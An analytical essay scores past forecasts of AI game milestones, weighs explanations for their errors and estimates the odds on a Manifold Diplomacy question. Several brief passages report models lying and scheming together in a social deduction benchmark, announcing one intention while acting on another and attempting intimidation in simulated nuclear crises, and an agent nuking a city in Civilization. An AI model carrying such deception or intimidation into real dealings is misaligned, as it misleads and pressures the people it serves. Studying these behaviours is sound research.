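The table leaves out some well-known forecasts. A forecast of "never" has no date, and the odds against Libratus were probabilities for a single match. The researchers' 2022 forecast of a poker win in 2027 has no wait ratio because Pluribus had already won in 2019. Levy, Hsu and Hyatt's answers to the Edmonton survey aren't listed separately because its median already includes them.

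### Comparing the groups

The perfect-information group contains chess and Go, and the hidden-information group contains poker, bridge and StarCraft. Diplomacy is the only game with negotiation. The next table gives each group's median wait ratio, with the number of forecasts in brackets. For an even number of forecasts, the median is the geometric mean of the middle two ratios.

| Forecasts counted | Perfect information | Hidden information | Negotiation |
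|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.11 (19) | Below 0.8 (7) | Below 1.3 (4) |
| All except remarks | 0.80 (9) | Below 0.7 (5) | Below 1.4 (2) |
| All, easier milestones | 1.11 (19) | 1.0 (5) | Below 1.3 (4) |
| All, harder milestones | 0.67 (19) | Below 0.8 (7) | Below 0.7 (4) |

In the first row, forecasts look slightly too late for games with perfect information and too early for games with hidden information. But the standard in that row is harder for StarCraft programs than for the others. They have to beat the best player in a fair match, while Deep Blue needed only one close win over Kasparov.

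The last two rows apply more even standards. The easier milestones include AlphaStar's first win over a professional in 2018 and NooK's bridge result in 2022. That row excludes two StarCraft forecasts made after AlphaStar's win. The harder milestones include chess machines being rated above every human (2006), a Go program beating Ke Jie (2017), and a Diplomacy program matching experts in long games, which none has done. With the easier milestones, the medians for perfect and hidden information are both close to 1. With the harder ones, all three groups of forecasts were too early. Switching from the easier to the harder milestones lowers the perfect-information median from 1.11 to 0.67, a larger change than the difference between the groups under either standard.

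The median for negotiation is not representative of any of the four forecasts. Brown and Kokotajlo predicted dates that were far too late, if Cicero's league result counts, and the other two forecasters predicted dates that were too early for harder milestones. The figures marked "below" are upper limits, which will fall if the open milestones remain unmet.

Forecasters could also have erred in both directions within a group, which a median ratio would hide. We can check this by measuring the size of each error regardless of direction, so that ratios of 0.5 and 2 both count as errors by a factor of 2. The median factor is 2.1 for perfect information, at least 1.25 for hidden information and at least 2.6 for negotiation. The negotiation figure is the largest, but it is based on four forecasts about one game.

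### Thirty forecasts, but six games

The thirty forecasts are far from independent. Ten of them share one outcome, Deep Blue's win in 1997. If that win had come in 2000, all ten errors would have shifted by three years. The forecasters also influenced one another, most obviously in the 2012 show of hands.

If each game counts once, the median ratios are 0.67 for chess, 3.7 for Go, 1.0 for poker, below 0.8 for bridge, below 0.7 for StarCraft and below 1.3 for Diplomacy. With so few games, even a perfect pattern would be weak evidence. Among the five games other than Diplomacy, chess and Go would have the two highest ratios by chance one time in ten, because there are ten possible pairs. In fact, Go has the highest ratio and chess is near the bottom. Diplomacy would have the highest ratio of all six games by chance one time in six.

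So the record can't rule out that forecasters have special difficulty with hidden information or persuasion, but they were also wrong by a factor of five about a game that has neither.

### Skills that feel human

Forecasters may have erred because people overestimate the difficulty of skills that seem to need intuition, nerve or charm. If so, the predicted dates should be too late for games that players describe in those terms, and about right or too early for games they describe as calculation.

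Go and Diplomacy fit this explanation. Levy expected slow progress at Go because experts couldn't explain good shape, and Brown thought an AI building trust with people seemed like science fiction. The idea dates back to at least 1960. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes a passage from that year by Simon, who expected machines to be capable of any human work within twenty years but thought people would keep their greatest comparative advantage in a few kinds of job, including services that depend on face-to-face interaction.

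Poker and chess don't fit this explanation. People think of bluffing as a very human skill, yet the 2016 median forecast for poker was right. Kasparov believed chess needed human imagination, yet most of the dated chess forecasts were too early. The 2016 researchers were further off on mathematics than on any game. Mathematical insight may feel human too, but if the explanation can be stretched to cover every late forecast, it doesn't explain much.

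Forecasters have also overestimated AI's social influence. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) compares the claims in Kokotajlo's 2021 essay with what happened. Most of the technical forecasts held up, but most of the political and cultural ones did not. Kokotajlo had expected a big surge in AI propaganda and thought AI persuasion would shift people's political views. He now says he was "probably just wrong" about the persuasion. His forecast of mass persuasion was too early, even though his Diplomacy forecast in the same essay was too late, at least by the league result.

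These two errors are compatible, because an AI that can win arguments in an experiment doesn't change a country's politics unless somebody uses it widely and people listen. But the errors are hard to reconcile with a general habit of underrating machines' social abilities.

### The era, and the habit of saying ten years

Alternatively, the errors may depend on when people made the forecasts. Both forecasts from before 1980 have ratios below 0.5. The nine from 1982 to 1993 have a median of 0.73, and the eight from 1994 to 2015 have a median of 3.7.

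One reason is the field's history. Muehlhauser dates the peak of AI hype to 1956–1973. After that, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, partly because the failure of early predictions had made them cautious. Levy gave the same reason for doubting Deep Blue.

Early forecasts varied more than the famous quotations suggest. Muehlhauser reports a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. Only 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, and 42% thought it would take more than 50.

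The effects of era and game also cannot be separated, because every forecast in the table from before 1994 is about chess and every one from 1994 to 2015 is about Go. Even forecasts made at the same time varied widely, with ratios from 0.33 to above 1.33 among the four answers from the 1982 championship.

A simpler habit could produce the same pattern. Eight of the thirty forecasts were for about ten years, and the actual waits varied enormously.

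| Who said about ten years | Made | Actual wait, years |
|---|---|---|
| Simon | 1957 | 40 |
| McCarthy | 1968 | 21 |
| Valvo | 1982 | 15 |
| Hsu | 2007 | 9 |
| Turing centenary audience (ten or more) | 2012 | 4 |
| Bostrom | 2014 | 2 |
| Coulom | 2014 | 2 |
| Brown | 2019 | 3 |

Someone who always predicts that an event is ten years away will name too early a date when it is more than ten years off and too late a date when it is less. Forecasts can therefore shift from too early to too late even if the forecasters' optimism doesn't change. This habit can't explain every forecast, since Newborn said five years and Hut said a hundred.

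Forecasters of human-level AI have a similar habit, but they predict a longer wait. In Armstrong and Sotala's collection, 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%) put it 16 to 25 years away. Fifteen of the predictions had already failed, and the waits predicted in those had much the same distribution.

Scott Alexander discusses a thirty-year version, called Platt's law, in Asterisk. He suggests that thirty years is far enough away that nobody asks which current research will produce the result, but close enough that the forecaster doesn't have to name an obstacle. A ten-year forecast may serve the same purpose for a game.

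Researchers need to question the same people repeatedly to distinguish this habit from reasonable revision. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a Forecasting Research Institute panel that does this.

### Extrapolation against impression

If forecasting method matters most, forecasts based on a measured trend should be more accurate than those based on general impressions in every kind of game. Only the perfect-information group has enough trend forecasts to test this. The five trend forecasts in that group were off by a median factor of 1.4 in either direction, compared with at least 2.4 for the other fourteen.

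Levy's forecasts offer the clearest comparison because he used both methods. He was off by three years when he extrapolated from the trend in chess ratings. Three years after that forecast, he gave his own opinion in the Edmonton survey and was off by 17 years.

Evidence from outside games supports the same conclusion. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) took part in a tournament on threats to humanity. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's questions had known answers. Individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, and the group's median forecast had no clear advantage over it. The rule did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, so it might do less well on game milestones.

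Forecasts based on trends can still be badly wrong. Bostrom knew that Go programs were gaining about a rank a year, yet he predicted a wait five times as long as the actual one. In chess, the wait was 3.5 times as long as the Deep Thought team predicted, although the team gave 1992 only as the earliest likely date.

A trend can also speed up. In January 2026, the best AI model succeeded about half the time on software tasks that would take a human expert about five hours. That task length had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied slightly under 20 hours by the end of 2026. That month, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra guessed higher, at 24 hours. By early March, a model released two and a half months after the previous one had an estimated length of about 12 hours, more than one doubling in a period when the trend implied less than half of one. The 95% interval was wide,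 from 5.3 to 66 hours, but in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) already thought her forecast was much too conservative.

Forecasters therefore have to decide which part of a trend to extend. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether a recent speed-up would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, so those forecasts underestimated progress.

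Social skills could also be harder to forecast because forecasters have fewer past scores to work from. Levy had nearly twenty years of chess ratings, while Brown and Kokotajlo had no comparable scores for negotiation. Armstrong and Sotala, drawing on research into expert judgment, note that experts do best when they get quick feedback and can break a problem into parts. If a lack of feedback caused the errors, regularly measuring how well AI systems negotiate against people should make forecasts of that skill more accurate. Poker is a partial exception, since the 2016 researchers had only a few match results and were still right.

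### Effort and money

Forecast errors might depend less on the type of game than on who decides to work on it. If so, predicted dates should be too late when a rich laboratory unexpectedly takes up a game, and too early when laboratories lose interest.

This explanation fits the games since 2014 well. DeepMind worked on Go and Meta on Diplomacy, and both milestones came sooner than most forecasters expected. Bridge never attracted a comparable effort, and DeepMind largely left StarCraft after 2019. Results came quickly once a large laboratory committed to a game. DeepMind announced its StarCraft II project in November 2016 and beat a professional 25 months later, and Brown started on Diplomacy about three years before Cicero's result.

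Those short waits may reflect selection, because laboratories have little reason to publicise projects that fail. Money accounts for only a few years of the error on Go, and it can't plausibly explain why Simon's forecast was off by thirty years. The explanation is also easy to apply after the event, because someone was working on every milestone that programs reached.

A fairer test would use forecasts with conditions stated in advance, like the bridge player's forecast of a win five years after IBM or Google decided to try.

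Participants in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI progress but were too optimistic about the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. The superforecasters' median forecast for 2024 was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Differences in investment may partly explain why the forecasts erred in opposite directions, though the tournament did not test that.

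### Winning without the expected skill

Forecasters may have judged correctly how hard a skill was for programs but been wrong to think that a program needed it to win. If so, their forecasts should put the win later than it happened, and tests after the win should find that the program still lacks the skill.

Diplomacy is the best example. Cicero reached the top 10% of its league, but in the later experiment it persuaded people only about half as often as they persuaded one another. Brown and Kokotajlo may have been roughly right about how hard negotiation is but wrong about how much negotiating skill the game requires. If so, their errors would be weak evidence about forecasts of persuasion. Similarly, Libratus bluffed well by calculating how often to bluff, without the ability to read opponents that poker players value.

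This explanation doesn't cover forecasts that were too early, such as Simon's. It also works less well where programs did acquire the skill. AlphaGo's networks learned to judge shape, even if they couldn't explain it. In the 2026 persuasion experiments, AI limited to human speed and length still matched coached champion debaters, so it needed speed and volume only to outperform them. There is also a risk that people will decide after losing that the real skill was something else.

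Of the five explanations, the era fits the table best, but the ten-year habit could explain most of that fit. The habit accounts for the change from early to late forecasts without assuming anything about the games, and the lack of effort accounts for most of the open outcomes. The claim that people overrate human-seeming skills may hold for Go and Diplomacy, but it fits the other games least well of the five.

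### Other studies of AI forecasts

Many recent forecasts have underestimated AI progress on tasks with no social element. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that forecasters in 2021 dramatically underestimated how well the best model would do by June 2022 on MATH, a set of competition problems. They expected a score of 12.7%. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI later achieved on four benchmarks, and experts gave 24.6%. Superforecasters gave only a 2.3% chance to the biggest surprise, a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025.

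Todd found that most forecasts from the 18 months to October 2026, including his own, also underestimated AI progress. In December 2024, for example, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a long-standing mathematics problem in about 2054. He found that AI company leaders were among the few who were too optimistic, and only slightly.

People who already expected very fast progress have forecast more accurately or have overestimated progress. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports that the project's scenario put the top score on a coding benchmark at 85% by mid-2025, when the best actual score was 74.5%. The respondents in Epoch AI's analysis, who also tended to expect rapid progress, gave a median forecast of 40% on a hard mathematics benchmark, and the actual score was 40.7%. Whether forecasters as a group seem to expect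 progress too early or too late therefore depends partly on who took part.

Forecasters' errors also depended on what they were forecasting. Open Philanthropy (2023) analysed 69 resolved questions from a Metaculus tournament on AI and found no overall bias, but only because opposite errors cancelled out. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing and in the number of research papers. The perfect-information median of 1.11 is misleading in the same way, because it combines chess forecasts that were too early with Go forecasts that were too late.

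AI seems harder to forecast than most subjects. In an analysis Alexander cites, Metaculus users beat a simple rule based on past frequencies by 0.88 on AI questions and 1.25 on all questions. In Open Philanthropy's prize tournament, forecasters averaged 0.70 on a score where higher is better, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on Metaculus.

Metaculus replied to criticism of its record by scoring 64 yes-or-no questions about AI. The community's Brier score was 0.207, and a version that gave more weight to users with good records scored 0.182. Both beat the 0.25 that comes from always forecasting 50%. Metaculus staff suspect that AI questions are harder, and they calculated that a perfectly calibrated crowd would have scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

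None of these scores separates social ability from other abilities. The closest evidence comes from forecasts of how people would respond to AI, one of which was too high and another too low. Epoch AI's respondents expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, and about 0.6% did. They also expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it was $30.4 billion. Epoch AI suggests that one reason was a shortage of good data to extrapolate. Forecasters of Diplomacy and persuasion also lacked such data.

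## What the record implies for forecasts made now

In a 2021 essay, Daniel Kokotajlo predicted that AI would match Diplomacy experts later than the date of Cicero's league result, and he predicted mass persuasion too early. In November 2026 he and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published a much broader forecast, which covers negotiation and persuasion but does not focus on them. Other current forecasts relevant to social or strategic ability either have no dates or come from prediction sites where few people have traded.

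### Better than top experts at virtually all tasks

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They say such an AI could automate all white-collar work, which includes selling, managing and bargaining. So anyone who gives such an AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2028 should give AI about a 50% chance of out-negotiating top experts by then. The chance could be higher, because AI might master negotiation without mastering everything else, or lower, because negotiation might be one of the exceptions that "virtually" allows.

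Lifland and colleagues' evidence is about AI research and programming. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues combined this with trends in how much AI helps researchers and programmers. Most of their methods predict that in 2027 a company would rather keep automated AI researchers than the best human ones.

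Forecasters who extended a measured trend predicted chess and Go milestones better than others did, which counts in favour of using this method to predict progress in AI research. But none of these trends measures negotiation. To forecast negotiating ability from them, Lifland and colleagues have to assume that automated researchers would quickly make AI better at everything else. Kasparov similarly assumed that a machine able to beat him could also write the best plays. The assumption is safer now, because the models that write code can also argue with voters, whereas Deep Blue could only play chess, but good results in coding still don't show how fast bargaining is improving.

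The group's dates have also moved quickly. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) moved the group's dates slightly earlier, using coding speed-ups and revenue as new evidence. Less than three months later, METR's estimate surprised the group, because even its most aggressive model had given an acceleration that large less than a 4% chance.

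All three revisions moved the dates earlier. Forecasters who use their evidence well shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, so three in the same direction are weak evidence that the most recent dates are still too late.

By contrast, the AI Futures Project's own scenario, *AI 2027*, predicted faster progress for 2025 than occurred. When the group graded the scenario's measurable predictions for that year, progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. A preliminary update in July 2026 raised this to about 75%. If that pace had continued, the scenario's wait ratio would have been about 0.75, close to the 0.73 of Levy's 1986 line for chess. Todd proposes a similar correction for the leaders of AI companies, whose six-month forecasts tended to come true in six to 18 months. Neither correction is specific to social ability.

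### Tasks with checkable answers

On the same day as Lifland's forecast, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that a "growing chasm" separates AI's performance on verifiable tasks from its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers AI agents wrote. *The missing quadrant* gives no date or probability for the gap, so nobody can score it as a forecast. But if its argument is right, AI should improve more slowly at negotiation than at mathematics.

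Games are a poor test of whether AI does better at tasks with verifiable results, because almost all games end with a clear result. Diplomacy is a partial exception, since the winner is clear but it is hard to tell whether a particular message helped. Cicero fit the pattern, with excellent moves and weaker persuasion. The 2026 persuasion experiments fit it less well, because AI changed more opinions about British policies than champion debaters did, even though no rule determines the best argument about a policy.

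A task may not need a checkable answer if developers can get feedback some other way. They can't verify an argument the way they verify a proof, but they can ask listeners whether it changed their minds and train a model on the answers. In the 2025 persuasion experiments, choosing replies by their predicted effect made open models more persuasive. Negotiation probably falls between proof and persuasion. A company immediately knows the price it agreed on, but it may take years to learn whether it lost the customer's goodwill.

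Kapoor and colleagues also expect human and organisational change to limit AI's effects on society more than capability does. Nardo argues that many methods that work for forecasting technical progress fail or mislead when people apply them to politics. A correct forecast of when AI could out-negotiate a diplomat might therefore be a poor guide to when a foreign ministry would let it negotiate.

### Live questions about strategy games

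Manifold, where users bet play money, has several questions about strategy games. The one closest to social ability, *Will general purpose AI models beat average score of human players*, is about Diplomacy, and it is the only one of the four below in which the AI must deal with people by talking. *In 2028, will an AI be able to play randomly selected computer* covers shooters and flight simulators as well as strategy games. *When will LLMs be better at Paradox grand strategy games* compares language models with the built-in opponents in long historical games such as Europa Universalis.

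| Question | Date of price | Forecast | Traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| General models beat the average human score at Diplomacy by 2028 | April 2026 | 56% | 12 |
| AI plays random computer games at an amateur's level in 2028 | April 2026 | 47% | 551 |
| AI beats top players at Civilization VI by the end of 2026 | April 2026 | 18% | Not shown |
| Language models beat built-in opponents at Paradox games | February 2026 | June 2029 | 6 |

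The random-games question has by far the most traders. Neither the AI nor the amateur it competes with may practise, and the AI has to succeed at only just over half of the games. The question's price dates from before November's results on ARC-AGI-3, the test made of small unfamiliar games, so the price is probably too low now.

The Paradox question would resolve as a success if the publisher put a language model in charge of its computer-controlled nations, even if no one measured how well the model plays. Traders therefore have to predict a business decision as well as technical progress.

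A game of Civilization shows why traders might doubt that AI will soon beat the top players. In *I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke* (2026), a developer who builds AI for governments describes an agent that was close to a diplomatic victory but failed for a hundred turns to detect that France was winning through cultural influence. The agent eventually destroyed Toulouse with two nuclear devices, but France still won. This is only one game, and the developer had good reason to pick a dramatic one.

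Patel (2026) ran many matches of Blood on the Clocktower, a social deduction game, between AI models and reports a similar weakness in *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*. The models bluffed inventively and carried out secret schemes together, but their long-term strategy was limited. Both accounts suggest that keeping a plan up to date over a long game may be harder for current models than handling trust and deception, which were the main worries of Diplomacy forecasters.

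Few people trade on most of these questions, but AI could now provide second opinions cheaply. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs finished only 0.26 points a question behind ten professional forecasters on Metaculus, a gap that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points. The result doesn't show that either team can predict AI milestones years ahead.

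### From a game to a real negotiation

A program can practise a game by playing against itself millions of times. Ataraxos, a program from four American universities, beat the four-time world Stratego champion Pim Niemeijer 15–1 with four draws, according to Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026). It had learned from 163 million games against itself. The same number of 14-minute conversations with people, like those in the persuasion experiments, would take about 4,300 years back to back. A company with millions of users could collect that many conversations in parallel, but it wouldn't know which ones had succeeded.

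A negotiation often has no clear winner. Suppose a seller would accept £80 for something, a buyer would pay £130, and they agree on £100. Both have gained, and since neither knows the other's limit, they can't tell who bargained better. Researchers can get around this by assigning each person a secret limit and paying them by how well they do, but this turns the negotiation into a game with a score and fixed rules. In a real negotiation, the buyer might ask for faster delivery instead of a lower price, bring in a rival seller or walk away.

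Relationships make the score harder still to define. Imagine that a supplier can gain £10,000 on this year's contract by lying about its costs. If the customer finds out, the supplier loses £5,000 a year in profit for the next four years. The lie pays on average only if

10,000 > *p* × 4 × 5,000, or *p* < 50%,

where *p* is the chance of discovery. A program that learned only from this year's contract would always lie. Cicero's planning, which looked only at a message's effect on the current turn, had a version of this problem.

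A designer can add memory and reputation to a game. Payne (2026), in *Shall we play a game?*, had language models play leaders in simulated nuclear crises. The models could announce one intention and act on another, and they remembered when an opponent had shocked them. They attempted deception and intimidation, and wrote about 760,000 words of reasoning. This game is closer to diplomacy between states than a single hand of poker is. But the opponents were other models, and nobody knows what real leaders would have done in the same crises.

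All this is a good argument against treating a win at Diplomacy as evidence that AI can manage a ten-year trade relationship. It is a weaker argument that AI won't learn to, because language models learned to talk without playing games. They learned mostly by predicting human text, which contains centuries of bargaining, flattery and apology, so nobody first had to define what it means to win a conversation. By 2026, later models could out-persuade champion debaters, which extrapolating from poker or StarCraft would not have predicted.

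That reply is strongest for a single typed conversation. Text helps less with long relationships, since people seldom publish what they were privately willing to accept or how the deal looked five years later. Researchers can still extract more than a final score from existing records. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, for example, used a language model to label tactics in games between people, following categories from sociology. Researchers could label transcripts of real negotiations the same way, but they would still need to find out which agreements lasted.

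A forecast about one-off bargaining by text can draw on the persuasion experiments and, to a lesser extent, on Diplomacy. Neither shows a rate of progress that could be extrapolated to negotiations that depend on years of trust, so forecasts about those should allow for large errors in both directions.

### Forty games by the end of 2027

Manifold's Diplomacy question copies Meta's test of Cicero. It resolves yes if general-purpose models beat the average score of human players over 40 games on webDiplomacy by 2028. The models don't have to do as well as Cicero did, but they can't have been trained specifically for Diplomacy. That rules out programs like *DipLLM*, a language model that was trained on 1.5% as much data as Cicero and outperformed it at the version of the game without messages.

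The Manifold price has hardly moved. It was 60% in January 2025, when ten people had traded, 61% that July, with eleven traders, and 56% in April 2026, the latest saved price, with twelve traders and about 1,300 units of play money bet. During those fifteen months models improved greatly, but the time left to test them fell from three years to less than two. The effects of these changes on the price might have cancelled out, but it seems more likely that hardly anyone was paying attention to the market.

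The forecast is easier to examine in two parts:

P(yes) = P(a model is able) × P(someone runs the test in time, if a model is able).

"Able" here means that a model would pass if someone ran the test. The product of two probabilities can't be larger than either one, so a price of 56% implies that each is at least 56%.

To pass, a model playing six people needs an average score above 14.3%, which is low compared with Cicero's 25.8%. Luck affects the result because there are only 40 games, and a model exactly as good as its opponents would pass about half the time. A model with a true average of 20% would pass about four times in five, even if one player took all the points in each game, which is when luck matters most.

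Cicero's record suggests that a Diplomacy program's moves will matter more than its messages. In *On the Diplomacy AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz called Cicero's strategy poor and argued that the program succeeded because messages were brief and opponents couldn't identify it. A Cicero co-author replied on Mowshowitz's blog that expert players considered its strategy and tactics extremely strong and saw room for improvement in its dialogue. General models are likely to have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. They write fluently, but in 2025 they still gave invalid orders and left units idle.

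Better instructions fixed much of that idleness, and the newest models learn unfamiliar games far faster than those of 2025. An 85% chance that some model will be able to do this by the end of 2027 seems reasonable. Someone more worried about the models' long-term planning might say 60%.

**Will anyone run the test?** Nobody appears to have published one in the four years since Cicero. Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough starting estimate for the next year. If something has happened *s* times in *n* years, its chance next year is

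(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2) = 1/6 = 17%.

The deadline is about thirteen months away, so the estimate needs little adjustment for time, but other evidence raises it. Most earlier models would have played badly, so there was less reason to test them. On Product Hunt's *AI Diplomacy* page, the makers of the project, in which language models play one another, replied to a question about human opponents that they would try to launch that next. The time required isn't a serious obstacle either. Cicero's 72 hours of play took about 430 hours of its opponents' time.

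On the other hand, the tournament announced in Every's *To Improve LLMs, Coach Them Like Athletes in an Arena* had people write instructions for AI players instead of playing against them, which wouldn't count. A laboratory that wanted to win at Diplomacy would probably train a model for it, and that would break the rules too. An estimate of 30% allows for both sides. The forecast is then

0.85 × 0.30 = 26%.

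The table shows how the answer changes with each estimate.

| Chance a model is able | Test 15% likely | Test 30% likely | Test 60% likely | Test 90% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 9% | 18% | 36% | 54% |
| 75% | 11% | 23% | 45% | 68% |
| 85% | 13% | 26% | 51% | 77% |
| 95% | 14% | 29% | 57% | 86% |

Raising the chance that a model has the ability from 60% to 95% adds only about 11 points to the forecast if the test is 30% likely to be run, whereas raising the chance of a test from 15% to 60% adds 38 points if the model is 85% likely to have the ability. Most of the disagreement between 26% and Manifold's 56% is therefore probably about whether anyone will run the test, as it was with StarCraft after 2019.

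The traders could still be right. In April, eight months remained for someone to run the test, and Manifold, which resolves the question itself, might accept a shorter series or a different website. A trader who expected that could reasonably put the second factor at 65%, which multiplied by an 85% chance of ability gives about 55%.

The eventual answer may not reveal much about negotiation. On the estimates above, the chance of a "no" is 74.5%. Most of that comes from the case in which a model is able but nobody tests it, which has a chance of 0.85 × 0.70 = 59.5%. After a "no" with no other news, the chance that a model was able would be

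0.595 / 0.745 = 80%,

down from 85%. A conditional question would be more informative. Manifold could ask whether a general model will pass if someone runs the 40 games, and return everyone's stake if nobody does. Its price would then be an estimate of ability alone.
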